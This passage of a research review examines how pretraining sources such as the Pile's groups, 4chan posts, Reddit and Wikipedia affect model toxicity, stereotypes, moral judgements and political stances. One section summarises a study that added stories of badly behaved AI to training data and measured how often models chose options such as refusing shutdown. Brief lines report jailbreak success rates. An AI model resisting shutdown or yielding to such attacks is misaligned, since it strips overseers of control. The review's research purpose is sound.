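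For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In one set of experiments they sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and trained nine models, each without one group. They then gave every model the same short training in answering questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions. They also measured how well the models recognised toxic text and how much of it they produced. The table gives each model's change from a model trained on the whole Pile:

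| Group removed | Share of the data | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
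| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Social | 1% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The amount of data removed does not alone explain the losses in question answering. Removing code and mathematics cut the data by 19% but barely changed scores, while removing books cut it by 7% and lowered them by 2.7 points. Longpre and colleagues think that books and web pages help because they cover so many subjects.

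The small changes in the table may be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated their runs with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data. For some corpora, the scores of billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. In the Pile results, all nine models did worse than the full-data model on questions about web pages, by 2.5 to 6.3 points, even when the missing text was only 1% of the data. The full-data model may have had a lucky run on those questions.

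The result for "social" text is also weak evidence about Reddit, because none of the Pile's 22 sources consists of Reddit discussions. The closest is the collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Removing it lowered toxic output by 5.2%, averaged over three measures. But two of those measures use prompts taken from an earlier collection of Reddit-linked pages. A model trained without such pages may have been less toxic partly because its training data was less likely to include the rest of those passages.

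Removing Wikipedia had a surprisingly large effect for its size, raising one measure of toxic output on harmless prompts from 45.4 to 49.4. This suggests that an encyclopedia's style may restrain a model's language, though the result also comes from a single run. The drop after removing books is less convincing because it comes mostly from a measure that fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.8.

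### Filtering for toxicity and quality

In a second set of experiments, Longpre and colleagues used Perspective, a Google tool for rating toxicity, to remove pages above a chosen score from a version of C4 made without the word blocklist. Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 points. Removing the least toxic 8% instead raised those scores by 1.7 points and produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity.

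The researchers also used Perspective to rate the models' output, so some of the apparent improvement may be specific to the kinds of toxicity that Perspective detects.

The researchers also tested quality filtering, using the classifier that filtered training data for two Google models, PaLM and GLaM. The classifier favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of pages raised question-answering scores by 2.5 points, even though the models had less text to learn from. Quality filtering also made models better at recognising toxicity, but it increased their toxic output.

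Books may be part of the reason, because they scored highly for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content of any group in the Pile. They can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages from C4 also increased toxic output. A developer who used a quality filter to improve a model's test scores could unintentionally make the model more offensive.

### Adding text from 4chan

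Removing a source also leaves a model with less text, which can affect the results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by keeping the amount of ordinary text constant, at about 20 billion tokens of C4, and adding posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, with the share of 4chan text ranging from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice with different seeds.

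They had first tried the idea on a toy model. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap for concept *i* as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts *j*

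Each *v* is a direction of length one, so E_i is 0 if a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it shares a direction with one of them. The toy model had four dimensions and learned 12 patterns, four from each of three artificial sources. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average overlap can't be lower than 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. When one source supplied very little text, its patterns overlapped more than the rest, but their overlap fell towards the average as the researchers added text from that source.

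A model that rarely encounters toxic text might similarly mix up toxicity with other concepts. To check this in the larger models, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless text using only a model's internal numbers. They trained one probe for each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of a text. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. More usefully, the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes.

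The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, shifts the internal numbers of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. They compared it with a prompt asking for respectful language and with two common kinds of post-training. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss is for ordinary web text:

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
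|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's language more than the C4 model's, so the fairest comparison is between models with a similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the C4 model with strong steering had a toxicity of 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. The 4chan model's advantage was small after training on example answers, the most common form of post-training.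 When the training data contained more than 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan text.

Li and colleagues also tried to trick the models into answering 200 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the steered 4chan model and 46% against the other steered model. With only 200 requests, that difference could be due to chance.

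The experiment shows that a platform's text can change a base model's behaviour in one direction and a finished model's in the other, so testing only one of them would be misleading. But 4chan is an extreme case, and even the smallest share tested, 5%, is far more than its share of C4, where it supplies only a few thousand tokens. The models were also small, and the researchers measured toxicity rather than political or moral views. The results don't show what half a percent of Reddit text would do.

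### How developers choose source weights

Developers rarely remove a whole source. They more often adjust the weights, and several methods now do this automatically. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, describe one of the best known, which has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the sources in their default proportions.
2. Train a second small model and keep comparing its loss on each source with the reference model's. Raise the weight of the sources where it is furthest behind.
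3. Average the weights over the whole of step 2 and use them to train the full-size model.

In step 2, the gap between the two models on source *i* is the excess loss λ_i, which is set to zero if the second model does better. The method multiplies each source's weight by e^λ_i, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two sources each have a weight of 50% and excess losses of 0.2 and 0.1, the first source's weight rises to 52.5%. A source therefore gains weight when it contains something the reference model has learned and the second model has not. The aim is to minimize the largest gap on any source.

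With weights from models of 280 million parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.5 points higher on five tests than one trained with the Pile's default weights. It matched the default model's accuracy with 2.6 times fewer training steps, and finding the weights took only 8% as much compute as training the large model. The weights themselves changed a great deal:

| Source in the Pile | Default weight | New weight |
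|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Hacker News | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Wikipedia's default weight is higher than the 2% in the Pile experiments above because the two groups counted the data differently. The effective number of sources falls from 11.7 to 2.6 if Common Crawl counts as one source, though the new mix probably draws on a wider range of individual sites than the old one.

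The weights also depend on the size of the small models. When Xie and colleagues used models with a billion parameters, Reddit-linked pages gained the most weight instead of Common Crawl. A developer could thus greatly increase the influence of Reddit's voters without deciding to. On another corpus, where eight sources started with equal weights, the method cut forums from 12.5% to 4% and raised conversations to 22%.

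This method needs labelled sources, which most crawled text lacks. Wettig and colleagues decided that there were too many web domains to use as labels, so they had a large model sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and news articles, and trained small classifiers to imitate it. They then searched for the best mixture much as the developers of Olmo 3 did, aiming for the lowest predicted loss on correct test answers. They searched topics and formats separately, using 512 models with 50 million parameters for each search. They limited upsampling to 6.5 times so that no category would run out of text. They then multiplied the topic and format weights, so pages in a topic with double weight and a format with triple weight got six times the weight.

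Researchers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, each search took nearly as much compute as training the final billion-parameter model. The better mixture raised the average test score by 3 points. Wettig and colleagues warn that the weights are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models.

Their categories are also too broad to isolate a platform. The large model often failed to distinguish comment sections from discussion forums, so the researchers merged the two. Reddit, 4chan and a gardening forum can all fall into the same category, even though their users and rules differ greatly.

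A third method chooses individual sites without any training. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) ranked sites higher when better models predicted their text more accurately, the same principle that PreSelect applies to single pages. They used 90 existing models and text from tens of thousands of web domains. In tests on models with 160 million parameters, the method matched the best filter from the DCLM competition.

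The method did less well in larger experiments. When Shum and colleagues used it to choose whole sites for a billion-parameter model, the model scored only about half a point higher on average than with random selection across seven tests, and lower on some. They blame the loss of variety from discarding so many sites.

Researchers could apply the same method to values by replacing the models' test scores with, say, their scores on a political survey, then looking for sites where left-leaning models predict the text unusually well. The result would only be a correlation, but it would suggest which sites to test in an experiment.

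### Experiments that test knowledge

All three weighting methods, like most experiments that compare sources, aim for lower loss or better scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the predecessor of the corpus behind Olmo 3, compared options by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and testing them on eight benchmarks for skills such as question answering and common sense.

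Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, ranging from 4 million to a billion parameters, on 25 versions of open corpora, including Dolma with and without its Reddit text. They trained each of the largest models in full with three seeds. This is close to the experiment needed to isolate Reddit's influence on model values, but they scored the models only on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

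Developers make this choice for practical reasons: they want capable models and expect to adjust values in post-training. Small base models also answer opinion surveys unreliably, while even a very small model can show progress on simple factual questions. As a result, developers can estimate how much a source contributes to a model's science score but have no comparable estimate of its effect on the model's values.

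### Pretraining experiments that measure values

A few recent experiments measure something closer to values. Of these, *IndoBias*, by Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026), comes closest to comparing sources. They wrote 544 pairs of Indonesian sentences that differ only in a key word or phrase, such as whether Sundanese people are known as friendly or cold. One sentence in each pair matches a common stereotype and the other contradicts it. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so a score of 50% means no overall preference.

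The researchers then pretrained models on six mixtures of text. In Indonesian, Common Crawl text led to more bias than articles that people had reviewed, such as Wikipedia and news. Adding text in local languages generally increased bias as well. This is direct evidence that the choice of source affects stereotypes in models. But a model may assign a stereotype high probability only because it has learned which phrases people use, so the results don't show that its outputs would endorse the stereotype. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human review, since encyclopedias, news articles and ordinary web pages also differ in subject and style.

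Other researchers have added or removed text on a single subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much about dangerous AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on an ordinary corpus. For another, they used a word list to find and remove pages about AI, which flagged 9.3% of the main training text. Two others were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

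The test consisted of scenarios with two options, such as whether to accept being shut down. About two thirds of the questions had matching artificial documents, with thousands of documents per question, and the rest had none. These are the rates at which the base models chose the bad option:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
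| Pages about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions the stories did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad behaviour make models worse is weaker. Guessing would give 50%, so both the 45% and the 51% may mostly reflect a model with no clear preference. Removing pages about AI had a clearer effect, although the list used to find them flagged over 9% of the corpus, so it probably removed a lot of other material too. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one run per corpus, so they can't tell how much the results would vary with another seed.

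The differences shrank after identical post-training but did not disappear. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the ordinary corpus chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good stories. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary-corpus model, much as the 4chan models became easier to steer. Training on good stories caused a small drop of 2 to 4 points in average scores on seven general tests.

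*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), goes further by measuring which values a model prioritizes. The researchers wrote a set of principles and had another model comment on about 10% of the documents in a corpus, in the first person and in line with those principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text. The same special marker preceded each comment and, later, the assistant's answers.

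They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The training data included the comments throughout for some models, only at the end for others, and not at all for the rest. They also prevented one of the models without comments from learning from documents that a classifier had rated as harmful. They then gave all the models the same post-training and tested them on dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them.

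The models that had the comments throughout training ranked truthfulness and justice highest. All the others, including the one trained with harmful documents filtered out, ranked learning and creativity highest. Early comments, unlike late ones, also led to safer choices in the dilemmas. The advantage of early over late comments grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points in the larger one. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones in helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

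This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' results. They added good stories only in the last 1% of base-model training and still got most of the benefit. After post-training, 15.2% of the model's choices were bad, compared with 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout. This may be because their stories closely matched many of the test questions, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their comments never targeted. If early text matters more for general values, experiments that add a platform's text at the end of training may underestimate its influence.

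The comments made up about half a percent of the corpus, close to Reddit's share after DCLM's filter. That amount of text can change a model's priorities, but the experiment did this under conditions that no real platform meets. The comments expressed one consistent set of principles, appeared across all kinds of subjects and carried a marker that linked them to the assistant. Reddit users disagree with one another, and nothing in ordinary training text marks their posts as examples for the assistant to follow. The benefits also shrank when the post-training did not match the comments.

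### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have pretrained models with different amounts of text from Reddit, Wikipedia or another large platform and then measured their political or moral views. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) treat a data mixture as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, which is a useful way to define what such an experiment would measure. If Y(a) is a model's score after training on mixture *a*, the effect of changing the mixture from *a* to *b* is the average of Y(b) − Y(a). They add that retraining for every mixture is often infeasible, so the experiment has to be limited to selected mixtures.

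Researchers could start by giving value tests to the models that Magnusson and colleagues trained with and without Dolma's Reddit text. This would require no new training, and the three seeds would show how much scores vary by chance. If small models give erratic answers, researchers could compare the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of counting their choices. Magnusson and colleagues found that probabilities from small models often better predicted which corpus would produce the best larger model. Models that take even less compute to train may be enough for studying stereotypes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that a small corpus can produce patterns of bias similar to those in BERT, a widely studied model.

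The full experiment could vary four sources: Reddit discussions, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and a group of large news sites. Researchers would first remove all four from a web corpus, along with any copies they could find on other sites. They would then add back one source at a time, at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% or 8% of the text. The small shares matter because theories of how sources affect models differ most in what they predict there. To make up 8% of 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia's text would have to appear about three times, but at that level repeated text still works almost as well as new text.

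Each addition should replace text of the same topic and format, and Wettig and colleagues' classifiers could identify that text. Reddit discussions would then replace discussions from other forums, so any difference between the models would come from Reddit and not from more conversation in the corpus. The experiment would not separate the effects of Reddit's rules, votes and users. Separating them would require varying which Reddit text is included.

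The tests should cover political stances, moral dilemmas, stereotypes and tone. The eight policy issues in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* would be a reasonable starting point for the stances. Researchers should ask every question both neutrally and in the platform's style. They should also test each model before and after identical post-training, because the 4chan results reversed between those two stages.

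With three seeds per mixture, only fairly large effects would be detectable. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the difference between two averages of three has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an effect would need to exceed roughly 3 points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Ten seeds would lower that threshold to about 2 points. Testing for a trend across all four shares would also help detect smaller effects.

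The cost can be estimated from earlier experiments. Li and colleagues trained each billion-parameter model within 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or at most 192 chip-hours for up to 25.7 billion tokens. At that rate, 100 billion tokens would take about 750 chip-hours. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 for each of their larger models. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, which is only an assumption, the bill would be:

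| Part | Runs | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters: four sources, four shares and three seeds, plus three runs without any of the sources | 51 | 38,000 | $115,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters: one source, present or absent, with three seeds each | 6 | 120,000 | $360,000 |

All 51 of the smaller runs together would take less computing time than Tice and colleagues used to train two of their models. Preparing the text and running the tests would add to the total.

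## Which people and documents finished models resemble

Nobody has run that experiment, so researchers who study finished models have to rely on resemblance. Some compare a model's answers with those of different groups of people, and others compare them with documents in its training data.

### Who writes on the platforms

If Reddit strongly influenced models, they should resemble its users. Those users were mostly young, mostly male and more often liberal than conservative in the 2016 figures that Gururangan and colleagues cited, but today's users may well be more varied. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly found that a large majority are men.

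These surveys show only roughly who wrote the text, because many people read Reddit without ever posting, and a few very active members can write much of what a community publishes.

### Matching answers to population surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this research by comparing models' answers with Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. It measured the difference using the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options. If half of the public chooses option 1 on a three-point scale and half chooses option 2, a model that always chooses option 2 is half a step away on average, while one that always chooses option 3 is one and a half steps away.

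*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that early work found large gaps between models and the public on contentious social issues. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, note that some of the models trained on human feedback leaned left. Human feedback comes after pretraining, so part of that leaning may not come from web text.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They used 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, and asked each model every question 20 times in English. They avoided the better-known World Values Survey partly because its questions and published results are probably in the models' training data.

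For each question, they took the model's most common answer and calculated its similarity to each person's answer:

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model.

The models' answers were closest to those of people who were richer, better educated and from more western countries. Occupation and religion also made a notable difference. A person's country predicted how similar their answers were to the models' about as well as all 15 social characteristics together, and using both gave much better predictions than using either alone.

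Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but a higher score may not mean that a model represents Europeans better. A model that always chose 3 on a five-point scale would score at least 0.6 with everyone. The questions that all ten models answered also exclude some of the most controversial ones, which some models refused to answer. Still, two models from one company can score very differently. Mistral Large scored 0.71 and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0.58, although the company presumably trained both on similar web text.

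### Do models know some peoples better than others?

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could imitate the people of a given country. They told it to answer 94 questions from the World Values Survey as a citizen, for each of 21 pairs of country and language. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy, and 72% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most.

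This suggests that the amount of text matters, but the method has weaknesses. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the national average by at least half of that average. On a ten-point scale, a miss of one point was therefore an error if the average was 2, but a miss of almost four points was acceptable if the average was 8. The researchers also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite the large amount of Chinese text. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation.

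*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 open models with those that people had made in their own languages. Agreement was highest in English (0.75 out of 1) and much lower in Arabic (0.47) and Hindi (0.32). This may be because English speakers are overrepresented in the training data. But a model that understands Hindi poorly would also agree less with people's judgements in Hindi, whatever its values.

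Models are also poor at reproducing differences within a population. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models answered questions on eight issues in the roles of 640 invented people of varying age, sex, education and region. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as whether the young or the old favoured an option more, the models got the direction right only 29 to 51 times. So researchers can't measure Reddit's influence by telling a model to answer as a young American man and treating its answers as that group's opinion.

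Models' moral judgements lean in a similar direction to their political views. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene a teenager laughs at an amputee, and in another an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company is doing. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity less harshly. In surveys of people, liberals differ from conservatives in much the same way.

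Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and most companies' newer and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis says this is consistent with an effect of post-training, but that the study can't identify the cause. The human ratings come from a study published in 2015, so some of the gap may also reflect changes in public opinion since then.

### Why resemblance does not identify a platform

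Educated liberals write much of the journalism, research and government advice on the web, so a model that resembles them did not necessarily learn its values from Reddit. Reward models, which score answers during post-training, can also have their own biases.

The groups in the European study don't match Reddit's membership especially well. The researchers report that education, income, occupation and religion mattered most. If a young and mostly male platform had shaped the models' values, age and sex would probably stand out too. This is only weak evidence against Reddit's influence, because the older figures on Reddit's membership describe American users and the survey covers Europeans.

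A better survey would record which platforms people use, then compare users and non-users of the same age, education and income. Wightman and colleagues had data on how long people spend online each day, but those data do not distinguish Reddit users from people who read the news. People also choose platforms partly for the views they expect to find there, so even in a careful comparison, a model could resemble Reddit users because both had absorbed the same ideas elsewhere.

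### A forum for moral verdicts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing models with what a platform's users wrote. The subreddit r/AmITheAsshole is well suited to this because people describe a personal conflict, such as one over refusing to pay for a brother's degree, and commenters decide who was in the wrong. The forum has 2.8 million weekly visitors, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

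Commenters use standard labels, which makes their verdicts easy to count. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) covers 1.26 million verdicts on posts from January 2017 to August 2019:

| Verdict | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|
| The poster is not at fault | 57% |
| The poster is at fault | 30% |
| Nobody is at fault | 7% |
| Everybody is at fault | 6% |

A model that always sided with the poster would agree with most commenters without having learned anything about the forum's morals. Commenters blamed self-described men more often than self-described women. A model could have learned this habit, and researchers could test for it by changing only the poster's sex in the same post. The difference in the forum itself might arise because men and women describe different conflicts.

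The verdicts are also not independent. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the forum. Some participants then saw what share of the forum had disagreed with them, but no arguments. In 15.9% of these cases they changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Reddit's commenters can read earlier verdicts before writing their own, so the forum's text may contain more agreement than its members would have reached separately.

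### How closely models match the forum

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' answers with the full spread of commenters' verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas. The dilemmas had 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each. They prompted each model once for every human judgement, then compared the shares of commenters and model answers that called the poster's behaviour acceptable. If 70% of commenters and 95% of a model's answers call it acceptable, the gap is 0.25.

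The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A panel that combined several models' answers did best, with a gap of 0.22. Russo and colleagues report that the dilemmas are spread almost evenly across levels of agreement. If the spread were exactly even, tossing a coin would also give an average gap of about 0.25.

The models matched the forum well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but had a gap of 0.30 to 0.34 when opinion was close to even, because they usually gave the same answer every time. A coin would do the opposite, matching the forum when commenters were evenly split and failing when they agreed. The models could recognise clear cases, but people who had never visited Reddit might judge those the same way. The resemblance was weakest in the harder cases, where morals particular to the forum would be more visible. *Who Gets the Kidney?* likewise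 found that models can agree with people in clear cases but differ sharply from them in contested ones.

The models' reasons also differed from the commenters'. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in both groups' explanations into 60 categories. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of the commenters'. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the commenters'. If the models learned moral reasoning from this forum, they seem to reproduce only a narrow part of it.

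Russo and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of the forum, with ages and sexes drawn from those that posters and commenters had disclosed. With these instructions, the match was slightly worse than the best GPT models achieved without them. This is weak evidence against the idea that cues in a prompt bring out a platform's views. But the researchers had already removed the forum's usual wording from the dilemmas, so other cues were missing.

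### Guarding against memorised posts

A model that had seen a post during training might repeat the post's verdict, so Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 r/AmITheAsshole posts from July to December 2024, after the GPT models' training data ended. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as an ordinary dilemma without the forum's language. Then they asked the same model three times whether each rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised.

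Results from factual tests suggest why rewriting helps. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models answered 100 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, in original and reworded form. When the new wording referred to things only indirectly, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Some of the reworded questions may just have been harder, but the researchers also found many of the law and ethics questions on the web.

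These precautions may leave an unusual sample, since most posts remained recognisable even after rewriting and only 7.2% survived. More importantly, the precautions prevent a model from recalling particular posts but not from applying norms it learned from older ones. Studying the forum's influence requires detecting those norms, and removing the forum's language may make them harder to find.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provide evidence on how much that language matters. They gave four models 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, along with altered versions of each. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when a model judged the same post again. Rewriting a post in the first person but without the forum's typical wording changed 21.3%. The original posts were already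 in the first person, so much of this difference could come from leaving out the forum's style. The instructions to the model also changed to fit the new format, however, which may account for part of it.

Asking for a verdict mattered even more. When told to choose a label, the models blamed the poster alone in 38.2% of cases. When they were given only the dilemma and could answer freely, the figure fell to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the answers gave no verdict. Most of the free answers offered support and practical advice. Another model converted these answers into verdicts. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on the exact label only 66% of the time, though they agreed far more often on whether the poster was to blame.

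A study that uses the forum's labels may therefore make a model seem much more like the forum than it is in ordinary use. The same result would appear if the model had learned the forum's habit of judging and post-training had then taught it to be supportive unless asked for a verdict. Testing the base model in both formats would help distinguish these explanations.

### The politics of the training text

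Comparing models with their training documents avoids the assumption that a platform's text reflects its users' opinions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* does this for three open model families. The researchers sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

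| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
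| Preferred answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In every dataset, at least 93% of the documents were neutral, meaning either centrist or nonpolitical. The post-training datasets contained less political text than the others, but that text leaned further left.

The labels contain many errors. On a test set of human-labelled news articles, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its left-leaning labels were correct 83% of the time, and its right-leaning labels 80%. On a smaller set of web documents, it found 81% of the left-leaning texts and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

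These errors probably make the imbalance look smaller than it is, because the classifier misses more left-leaning than right-leaning text. False alarms would have a similar effect. The published rates imply about 140 on the left and 120 on the right in the news test, and adding similar numbers to both sides brings a ratio closer to one. But news articles are a poor guide to errors on recipes or product pages, which make up much more of the web than news does.

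As a check, the researchers looked for documents from 94 popular American news outlets in the three corpora that record web addresses. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3, and right-leaning outlets supplied 0.20%. Across the three corpora, left-leaning outlets accounted for 80% to 86% of the combined total. But the researchers had classed 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, as left-leaning, so the result would be similar even if every outlet supplied the same amount of text.

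The outlet figures are more useful for judging how concentrated political text is. Together the 94 outlets supplied about 1.3% of Dolma 3's documents, while 6.0% of all its documents were left- or right-leaning. Even if every page from these outlets were political, they would account for only about a fifth of the political documents. The rest must come from smaller news sites, blogs, forums and other sources.

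### Do models share their data's stances?

The researchers then measured support for eight broad policies, such as environmental protection, a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. For each policy, a dataset's stance is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The result is 1 if every document with a position supports the policy and −1 if every one opposes it. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59. In the same sample, 234 supported limits on migration and 280 opposed them, which gives −0.09.

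To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in 72 forms and sampled 30 answers to each form. They then calculated the correlation between each model's eight stances and those of its training text:

| Model | Compared with | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
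| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, trained on example answers | Those answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, trained on preferred answers | Those answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, finished assistant | Preferred answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons involve versions of Olmo 3, so it mostly reflects one family of models. Each correlation uses only eight points, so the intervals are wide. The Pythia result is not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers, a common problem with base models.

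They also warn that the correlations do not show causation. Changing the data might not change a model's stances by a corresponding amount.

### Four corpora that agree

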